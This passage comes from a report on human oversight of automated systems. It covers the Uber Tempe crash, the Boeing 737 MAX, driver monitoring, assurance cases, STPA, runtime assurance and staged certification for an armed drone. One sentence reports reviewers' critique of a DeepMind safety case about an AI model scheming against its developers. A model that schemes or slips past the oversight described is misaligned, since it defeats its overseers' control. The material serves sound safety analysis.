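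Bode and Watts go further and conclude that human control of such systems has become meaningless in some situations. They study disasters, so their evidence leaves out the occasions when a crew correctly refused to fire. The embedded reporter they quote said that Patriot operators wondered whether some of the missiles on their screens were real, so those operators evidently did not trust everything they saw. To find out how much control operators had, researchers would need to count the false tracks that crews rejected as well as the two that led to shoot-downs.

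### What hindsight adds

An investigation can show how a particular failure happened, and that a protection designers relied on could fail. It gives much weaker evidence of how often crews overtrust a system. Investigators also know the outcome before they start, so they can easily pick out the important clue from everything else that was on the screen.

A member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war. The paper deserves credit for warning about the right kind of problem in advance, but hindsight can make predictions look more accurate than they were. General warnings about complacency and poor training would fit many accidents, and Hawley himself says his field can predict the kinds of error better than their number or timing. Bode and Watts also draw on his work, as do Kahn and colleagues, so their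 agreement with him is not fully independent support.

Investigators could reduce the effect of hindsight by replaying the recorded tracks to other trained crews without telling them the outcome. The replay would have to include real missiles and harmless false tracks, and the crews would have to work without the same missing equipment and with the same one minute to decide. If most crews fired at the Tornado, disciplining the original crew would do little to prevent another shoot-down. If most held fire, investigators would have reason to examine what the original crew did differently.

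## Civil accident investigations: a self-driving test car and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Defense Science Board could not establish exactly why Patriot fired on friendly aircraft in the Iraq war, because too little data survived. Civil accident investigators often have much more data, because airliners and self-driving test cars carry recorders. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, used such recordings after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. In each case, engineers had relied on a person to step in when the automation failed.

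### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 44 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with experimental self-driving software, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

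| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
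| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans to slow gradually |

The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

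The sensors had detected the woman in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Whenever it changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been. It was also not programmed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the next lane.

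Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real and the operator could take over, but she received no alert. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not if it could merely soften the impact.

The delay probably mattered less than the failure to predict the woman's path. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking within the software's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed only to between 30 and 35 mph.

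The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have done better. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. In the simulations, its system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 cases and cutting the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got a similar result on a test track with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy.

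### When the safety driver trusts the car

The operator was the main protection against the software's mistakes. Uber had given her three weeks of training, which covered jaywalking pedestrians, and she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The company required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot above the brake. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

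The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency also contributed, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

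The operator relied on the software far more than its abilities justified. Nobody measured how much she trusted the car, and she may have watched the show partly out of boredom or disregard for the rules. Her experience may also have encouraged her to rely on the software. Even if none of her 73 laps had included a dangerous failure, the true rate could still have been as high as one in every 25 laps, at 95 per cent confidence.

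About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert told the operator that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had taken as long to respond to Volvo's collision warning, she would have been half a second too late, although people may react faster to a more urgent sound. This is a reason to combine a warning with automatic braking rather than rely on the warning alone.

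Tate's argument that safety drivers are prone to overtrust rested largely on evidence from other operators. The Tempe crash provides direct evidence, and its operator was not the only one at Uber to break the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors reviewing in-car videos caught 18 operators violating the company's phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its written penalty for using a phone at the wheel was dismissal. Supervisors rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation, so many more operators may have done the same. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance.

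Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, who used a tablet that made recording easier. This let Uber run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection while giving the remaining operator more to do, including a task that took her eyes off the road.

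If two people each independently looked away 34 per cent of the time, both would be looking away at the same time about 12 per cent of the time. Real pairs would not be independent. The person with the laptop had good reason to look down, but a driver is less likely to watch television with a colleague beside her.

The usual test records can miss an operator's inattention. The 26.5-second glance caused no accident or takeover, so it would not have appeared in a count of either. Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its software driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. A manager who read that list could easily have concluded that the safety drivers were doing their job. Reviewing videos chosen at random would have been more informative. If operators used their phones on one trip in ten, a review of 30 random trips would have a 96 per cent chance of including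 at least one trip with phone use.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Two people again rode in each car, and nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also created a separate safety department, which it had lacked at the time of the crash.

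Uber's engineers kept Volvo's safety systems switched on, removed the braking delay and made the software remember an object's past movements when it reclassified the object. In their simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This suggests that the engineers fixed the faults that led to this death, but a simulation of a known accident provides little evidence about how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

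At the time, developers could choose whether to send a safety self-assessment to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make these self-assessments compulsory for tests on public roads and judge whether each developer's safeguards were adequate, including its monitoring of operators. It also urged Arizona to require every developer to submit an application that included a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

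### The response Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed too high an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. They could stop it completely by flipping two cutout switches, but then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

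On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than its twin. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the other. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that they later switched the electric trim back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

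The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines why Boeing expected pilots to cope with an unintended activation of MCAS. Boeing classified this hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the controls. It also assumed that they would counter it with the ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve such forces.

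Boeing tested the assumption in an engineering simulator, where pilots experienced the stabiliser movement that MCAS would cause. But the engineers produced this movement directly, without simulating a faulty sensor that could trigger it, so the test left out the other alarms such a sensor would set off. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crews also received alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the simulator pilots, they had to interpret several alarms before they could decide which procedure to follow first.

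The behaviour of MCAS may also have made the fault harder to recognise. Boeing expected pilots to identify a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but on these flights the first movement stopped after nine or ten seconds, and later ones came at intervals after the pilots had corrected the trim.

A different crew had recovered from the same sensor fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After several MCAS activations, the captain used the cutout switches, turned the system back on, saw the problem return and cut it out again. The crew also worked through two other checklists, for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes, and landed safely. They found the right response, but not as promptly as Boeing had assumed a crew would.

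If 99 per cent of crews would recover from such a fault, the chance that at least two of three crews would fail is about 3 in 10,000. These three flights are therefore strong evidence against assuming that recovery is nearly certain. They cannot establish the true recovery rate, because investigators always examine crashes but may not examine successful recoveries.

The crashes were not chiefly a case of overtrust. The Lion Air pilots repeatedly fought MCAS rather than leaving it to fly the aircraft. Boeing and the FAA had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and act quickly under a heavy workload. Teaching pilots to be more sceptical of automation would not have corrected that assumption. The NTSB said its report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report relied on preliminary accident reports, and it is better evidence about Boeing's safety assessment than about why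 each crew acted as it did.

### Testing the assumption properly

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two asked the agency to require manufacturers to reconsider any safety assessment for the 737 MAX and other airliners that assumes pilots will respond immediately and correctly to an unexpected control movement. Manufacturers would have to consider every alert that might accompany the fault, then change the design, procedures or training where needed. The NTSB also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators.

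Two more recommendations called for validated methods of testing how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and for rules that require manufacturers to use them. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The FAA guidance that let Boeing assume that pilots would respond appropriately dated from 1988. The last two recommendations concerned displays that would help pilots identify the most urgent action when several alarms sound at once. French investigators had found a similar problem in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose crew could not quickly connect a series of failure messages with the right procedure.

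Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the 737 MAX flight manual. The new text described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian aircraft still crashed four months later. The FAA then issued an emergency order of prohibition (FAA, 2021). By September 2019, Boeing had developed a software update that added layers of protection to MCAS, and it was revising procedures and training.

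### Driver monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Many ordinary drivers now do much the same job as Uber's safety driver, but without her training or a supervisor. With partial automation, a car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for hazards. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB urged six manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

Detection was still inadequate in two 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers both. In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary car while its driver was probably distracted by the navigation display. In Philadelphia, a drunk driver hit two stationary cars. Neither the drivers nor the Fords braked, and three people died.

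In March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the cars' monitoring systems missed glances away from the road. Even when the system issues an alert, it may not be enough. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the San Antonio driver received two warnings to watch the road about 30 seconds before the crash.

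The NTSB called for federal performance standards, better monitoring, compulsory crash recorders and changes to BlueCruise to limit speeding. Shepardson, of Reuters, reports that drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking while using the system. Ford replied that investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Even a system that works as designed can require more attention than drivers give it. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence of overreliance because alcohol was involved, and a drunk driver might have crashed without automation too.

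NHTSA is investigating a different problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also requires constant supervision. In 2026 the agency upgraded an inquiry into nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or did not warn drivers in time for them to react (NHTSA, 2026). Driver monitoring alone would not solve this, because even an attentive driver cannot easily tell that the software has stopped detecting the car in front.

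NHTSA's inquiry covers 3.2 million Tesla vehicles. Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that Tesla estimates a later update might have affected three of the incidents. NHTSA planned to test whether that update detects poor visibility and alerts drivers soon enough. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations by cars using the software.

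A driver's account of a crash can also be wrong. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. Uber's operator had likewise said she was using the work tablet just before the crash in Tempe, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Without recorded data, investigators could have blamed the software for the Texas crash and a work task for the Tempe crash.

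These investigations do not show whether supervised driving systems are safer than ordinary driving. Condon counts 46 special NHTSA investigations over a decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology, more than a dozen of which involved deaths. Calculating a crash rate would also require the miles driven with the systems on, and a fair comparison would require data on human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions.

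### What this means for military systems

Uber and Boeing both counted on a human response they had not tested under realistic conditions. Uber's operator had no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact, while the 737 MAX crews had several warnings at once. A military test team could make either mistake. If it stages a sensor fault in a drone, it should include every alarm the fault would trigger. It should also check at random times whether its safety operators are watching.

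Neither case shows how often a military crew would miss a failure, and Tempe involved only one operator. The correct responses, braking for the pedestrian and disconnecting the faulty system, were also clear, at least in hindsight. A Patriot crew has a harder decision, because holding fire can be fatal if the track is a real missile. An enemy may also try to deceive the sensors or overload the crew with false alarms, a problem neither Uber's operator nor the airline pilots faced.

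## Engineering assurance methods and what they assume about the operator

Engineers can expose untested assumptions about people, like those Uber and Boeing made, before a system enters service. They can write out the full argument for the system's safety, search the design for dangerous interactions, prove properties of the software, add an automatic backup, or widen the system's authority one task at a time. These methods focus closely on the machine, but each also relies on assumptions about the person supervising it.

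### An assurance case for stopping a wrong engagement

Exhaustive testing of a complex autonomous system is impractical. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) explain in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that testers cannot even construct a representative sample, because nobody knows how often each combination of inputs, memory and mission conditions will occur in service. They recommend building an argument from all the available evidence, as the US military already does for explosives, where the acceptable chance of a catastrophic accident is typically below one in a million.

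An assurance case is a structured argument. As the Department of Defense describes it, engineers start with a top claim, break it into subclaims specific enough to test, and explain how the evidence supports each one. They also record defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and try to answer them.

For the armed drone, a claim that "the operator stops a wrong engagement" would be too vague to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim identify the software version, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority and how much risk is acceptable. A better claim would be that crews with up to a year's experience of version 4, reviewing at most 20 proposals an hour over towns in daylight, stop at least 90 per cent of wrong proposals before the drone fires. The acceptable risk determines the percentage. If 20 proposals in 1,000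 are wrong and the commander will accept crews missing two of them, crews must catch the other 18, or 90 per cent.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices that something is wrong | Unexpected failures staged during a normal workload | Real failures are harder to spot than the staged ones |
| She understands that she must reject the proposal | Crews' accounts of what they saw and what they expected the drone to do next | A software update has changed the drone's mistakes |
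| She has enough time | Time from the first visible sign to a completed rejection, including radio delay | The drone attacks faster in service than in the trial |
| She has the authority to reject it and is willing to use it | Written orders, and trials in which a commander presses for speed | Crews fear blame if a target escapes |

The assurance case should include the operator's willingness to act, because formal authority is not enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists willingness among the things an overseer needs, along with permission, skill and a correct understanding of the situation. Timing also matters. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out that an intervention may work only within a certain period, so a correct rejection is a failure if it arrives after the drone has fired.

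An assurance case can be weak even when each of its subclaims is strong. Suppose operators notice 95 per cent of wrong proposals, understand 95 per cent of those they notice, have time to act on 98 per cent of those they understand, and are willing to reject 99 per cent of those they have time to act on. They then stop about 88 per cent of wrong proposals, which is below the target. Testers also should not multiply figures from separate trials without checking that they are independent, since an operator who notices a problem late, for instance, has less time to act on it. Measuring the whole sequence in one trial is safer. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring detection, the quality and speed of interventions, mental workload and recovery, rather than only checking that an approval button exists.

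Suppose that 29 newly trained operators each face one unexpected wrong proposal, and all of them reject it. This is just enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such operators catch at least 90 per cent of such proposals. But the top claim covers crews with up to a year's experience, and nobody has tested the experienced crews. Their untested detection rate defeats the claim even without evidence that they do worse, because nothing in the argument shows that they do as well.

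Engineers could respond by testing experienced crews or by limiting the claim to new crews. They could also show that the drone is acceptable even if the operator catches nothing, but its failure rate would then have to be 2 in 1,000 rather than 20 in 1,000.

Outside reviewers found a similar gap in a Google DeepMind safety case that argued an AI model could not scheme (pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes). According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers objected that the case relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what the overseers would do. They warned that automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure could weaken that oversight.

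### What civil standards ask about people

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that several industry standards now promote assurance cases. One is UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It requires a safety case but lets developers choose much of the evidence. Its drafters intended it for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so developers cannot make up for weak software by assuming an alert driver will step in.

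ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, such as when a camera works as designed but fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car usually steers well. Designers who follow the standard therefore have to anticipate some overtrust and cannot treat it as purely the driver's fault.

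The University of York has published guidance on building assurance cases for autonomous systems. Its AMLAS process, which the Department of Defense suggests for systems that use machine learning, takes developers from safety requirements through training data and testing to deployment. AMLAS covers the machine-learning component, and a companion process called SACE covers the whole system in its surroundings. Developers could assemble a thorough case for the drone's target recogniser without any evidence that crews catch the recogniser's mistakes, so that evidence has to appear in the case for the whole system.

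### Tracing unsafe decisions to mistaken beliefs

Engineers can answer a defeater only if they have thought of it. Traditional hazard analysis looks mainly for parts that might break. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, also looks for accidents in which every part works correctly but the parts interact badly. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for applying it in four steps.

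The team begins by naming the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. For the drone, the losses might be civilians killed in a wrong strike and friendly troops killed after an enemy vehicle escapes. The drone is in a hazardous state when, for example, it is about to fire at a vehicle that is not a legitimate target.

Next, the team draws the control structure. The commander gives orders to the operator, who sends approvals and rejections to the drone's software, which controls the flight and the weapon. Feedback travels the other way, as video, target labels and confidence scores.

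The team then considers how each control action could be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four ways, which the table applies to the operator's power to reject or pause an engagement.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| She does not take it when she should | She lets a wrong proposal stand |
| She takes it when she should not | She rejects a correct proposal, and the enemy vehicle attacks troops |
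| She takes it too early or too late | She rejects the proposal after the drone has fired |
| She stops too soon or continues too long | She releases the pause button before the drone has dropped the target |

In the last step, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen. In STPA, every controller, human or machine, has a process model, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes as its beliefs about the state of whatever it controls. The controller chooses its actions based on those beliefs. Overtrust enters the analysis here because it often rests on a mistaken belief about what the machine can do.

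*Engineering for Humans* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2016), a presentation on automated parking by researchers from MIT and General Motors, breaks this step down further for human controllers. It separates flaws in a person's beliefs, flaws in how the person revises them, and unsafe decisions. Suppose a software update has made the drone worse at recognising buses. The operator still believes it recognises them reliably, because the screen looks the same and nobody sent her the release notes. Even if she doubts a label, she may approve the proposal because she expects the drone to check again before it fires.

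These causes need different remedies. Training could correct her belief about buses, a notice on the screen could prompt her to revise it, and a clearer procedure could tell her that no second check exists. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) similarly lists missing or delayed feedback, inaccurate mental models and faulty instructions among the causes analysts consider for human operators. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) applied the extended method to the Air France 447 accident to understand why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the pilot at the time.

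The team also has to consider correct actions that have no effect. The operator might reject a proposal but lose the radio link before her rejection arrives. Or the software might give the rejected vehicle a new track number and propose it again. If a test recorded only her decision, both cases would count as successes.

The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team of experts applied STPA after the required airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of the procedures for passing control between people and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the transition safe may itself have been unsafe.

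The required reviews had left gaps, but the numbers do not show that STPA is better than other methods, since another group of experts might have found many of the same issues by looking again. The Department of Defense also cautions that the results depend on the analysts' expertise and do not directly include probabilities. STPA can identify an operator's outdated belief as a possible cause of a wrong strike, but testers have to stage that situation to find out how many operators would make the mistake.

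### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a model of a system has a certain property in every case the model allows. In model checking, software explores all the states that a finite model can reach. In theorem proving, engineers construct a proof with the help of an interactive program.

Suppose engineers model the drone's firing logic. The model includes four operating modes, three radio link states, six target statuses and whether or not the operator has approved, which makes 144 combinations. The engineers want to prove that the drone never fires at a vehicle unless the operator approved that same vehicle in the previous ten seconds. The model checker might find a sequence that breaks this rule, such as one where the operator approves track 12, the software merges it with track 15, and the approval carries over to the wrong vehicle. Ordinary tests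 could easily miss such a rare sequence. After the engineers correct the logic, the checker can confirm that no sequence in the model breaks the rule.

The proof applies to the real drone only as far as the model matches it. If the real radio sometimes repeats old messages and the modelled one never does, the drone could still fire on an outdated approval. More detailed models also become too large to check. Adding 40 yes-or-no variables to this model would multiply the number of combinations by about a trillion.

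Neural networks are especially hard to verify formally. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) report that formal methods for neural networks still work only for small state spaces and short periods, which makes them impractical for complex spacecraft control. For the drone's recogniser, engineers also cannot state the property they would like to prove, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a tank.

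Engineers also have to decide how to model the operator. If they let the modelled operator approve or reject anything at any time, the proof holds whatever the real operator does, but it does not show whether she approves the right targets. They can instead assume that she rejects every wrong proposal within five seconds. They might then prove that the drone never fires at the wrong vehicle, but only for an operator who never makes a mistake. They cannot prove the assumption, because a person has no complete specification and her behaviour changes with fatigue and experience.

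A probabilistic model can include an imperfect operator. If 1 per cent of proposed strikes are wrong and the operator catches 80 per cent of those, the chance of at least one wrong strike in 200 engagements is about 33 per cent. If she catches only 10 per cent, it is about 84 per cent. The calculation is valid for either detection rate, so the rate itself has to come from tests with people.

A proof could also encourage overtrust. A crew told that the drone is "formally verified" may assume the proof covers target recognition, when the engineers proved only that the drone waits for approval. A good briefing would explain what the engineers proved and which errors the crew still has to catch.

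### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance protects a system while it operates, including in situations that engineers did not test. Suppose the drone must not cross a border. Its primary controller is complex software that chooses the route. A simpler monitor checks the drone's position and speed every half-second, and a backup controller can only brake to a hover. A switching rule gives control to the backup if the primary controller's next command would take the drone out of a safe set of states.

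Engineers often define the safe set with a function h(x), where x is the current state of the drone. The state is safe when h(x) ≥ 0. For the border, they could use

h(x) = p − v² / (2a) − b

where p is the distance to the border, v is the speed towards it, a is how hard the drone can brake, and b is a buffer for errors. The middle term is the distance the drone needs to stop.

Suppose the drone is flying at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The buffer is 10 metres. At 100 metres from the border, h is 100 − 50 − 10 = 40, so the primary controller stays in charge. At 65 metres, h is 5, which is still safe. But if the drone continued at the same speed, it would be 55 metres from the border at the next check and h would be −5. The monitor therefore switches to the backup now, and the drone stops 15 metres short of the border. While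 it brakes, the distance to the border and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount, so h stays at 5.

This guarantee holds only if the drone can brake as hard as assumed. If a strong tailwind reduced its deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the drone would need 80 metres to stop and would cross the border by 15 metres, even though the monitor had followed its rule.

Some designs, called filters, adjust the primary controller's command instead of replacing it. At 65 metres, a filter could slow the drone to about 19 metres per second over the next half-second while the primary controller still chooses the route. Hobbs and colleagues report that filters can enforce several limits at once, but switching designs usually handle only one or a few and may intervene more than necessary. When engineers cannot describe the safe set with a formula, the monitor can simulate the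 next part of the flight and check whether the drone would break a limit.

According to the Department of Defense, runtime assurance also lets testers try more adventurous behaviour without risking a catastrophe. But the department warns that safety boundaries with many dimensions are hard to define, and that the monitor itself needs verification and validation.

### Can operators overtrust the backup?

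Runtime assurance reduces dependence on the operator for hazards like the border. The monitor reacts within half a second whether or not she is watching, so her detection rate hardly matters.

It does much less to prevent a strike on the wrong vehicle. Engineers can write h(x) for the border because the drone can measure distance and speed, but no sensor directly measures whether the people in a vehicle are civilians. If the monitor relied on the same recogniser as the primary controller, it would tend to repeat the recogniser's mistakes. The operator therefore remains the main protection against misidentified targets.

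The backup monitor may also make the operator less vigilant. Suppose it reduces the wrong proposals that reach her from 10 in 1,000 to 5. If she still catches 80 per cent of them, the number she misses falls from 2 to 1. If she relaxes and catches only 50 per cent, it rises to 2.5, which is worse than having no monitor. In this example, the monitor reduces the number of missed errors only if she catches more than 60 per cent of the wrong proposals that reach her.

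This danger is plausible, but direct evidence is scarce. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports that people initially assume machines are perfect, so an operator who has never seen the backup fail might expect too much of it. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes the risk of overtrust as one where people unintentionally violate the automation's critical assumptions and still rely on it. For example, an operator might send the drone towards the border in a gale because she does not know how much braking the monitor assumes.

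*Safety with Agency* (2025) reports what it calls the first systematic study of how human operators and safety filters interact. Its 83 participants drove with no filter, with a filter that ignored their input and intervened only at the edge of the safe set, or with one that took account of their steering and braking. The researchers expected this last filter to improve safety and satisfaction without reducing the driver's sense of control. These measures are useful, but a driver can be safe and satisfied while paying less attention. To test for overtrust, researchers would have to check whether drivers with a filter were slower to notice a hazard that it did not cover.

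Operators may also undertrust a monitor that intervenes too often and switch it off. For this reason, the F-16's collision avoidance system lets pilots choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, which causes fewer unwanted interventions but gives less protection.

A test team can check for both problems by measuring how often crews catch failures that the monitor cannot, with the monitor on and with it off, and by recording how often crews disable the monitor. If crews catch fewer of these failures with the monitor on, its designers should not count its full theoretical benefit in the assurance case.

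### Testing a spacecraft step by step

New autonomous systems often face what Hobbs and colleagues call a "trust gap". Officials distrust the systems because they have had too little testing, and this distrust keeps officials from allowing more. The team's 2026 framework for spacecraft is meant to close this gap with a series of increasingly realistic tests.

Engineers begin with simple simulations, which take little enough computing power to run thousands of times, and then move to more detailed ones. Next, they run the software on the same type of processor the spacecraft uses while a separate computer simulates the flight. They then connect real parts, such as the board that controls the spacecraft's orientation. If the team needs to test cameras or other sensors, robots can imitate the spacecraft's motion. The last step is a test in orbit. At every stage the software's decisions affect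 what happens next, so engineers can see how mistakes build up, which they cannot do in tests that only replay recorded data.

Hobbs and colleagues applied the framework to a neural network that had to point a small satellite's sensor in a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with additional hardware. In the processor tests, the team found an error in how pointing commands were calculated and saw that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. In orbit, the satellite kept the sensor away from the Sun, and its behaviour closely matched the ground tests.

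Eight hardware tests were enough to find integration faults but too few to establish reliability. Even if all eight had been perfect, they would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For the comparison with the flight, the team reran the ground tests using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The close match is good evidence that the simulations were realistic, but the team did not predict the result before the flight.

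The team also tried a watchdog, which is software that predicts when the network will perform badly. It began to predict worse performance about 900 seconds into the test, and at about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30 degrees off its target. That would have given an operator almost six minutes' warning. However, the network had turned the sensor away to avoid the Sun, so an operator who took the warning as a sign of failure might have overridden a correct decision.

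The framework includes tests with people to examine their workload, their situational awareness and how they exchange control with the software. The case study reports no such tests and leaves the performance of the runtime assurance system to later work. Its results are therefore encouraging evidence about the neural network, but they do not show whether an operator would respond correctly to the watchdog.

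### Widening authority one task at a time

Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate convincingly. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020) proposes treating them like medical residents, who do simple procedures under supervision before moving on to riskier ones. Officials would first approve a system's least risky capability for use in the field. While using it, the system would record what it would have done with its riskier capabilities. If the recorded decisions were safe, officials could widen the system's authority and reduce supervision.

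The Department of Defense describes a similar approach called task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for particular tasks as evidence about each one accumulates.

| What the drone may do | Evidence about the drone | Test of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Make proposals that the crew cannot see | Share of hidden proposals that were right | None, since nobody relies on the proposals yet |
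| Propose targets over desert, with approval required | Failure rate over desert | Detection rate when approving desert targets |
| Propose targets over towns, with approval required | Failure rate over towns | Detection rate over towns, using crews with desert experience |
| Fire over desert unless the operator vetoes | Failure rate when the drone chooses when to fire | Share of wrong engagements she vetoes in time |

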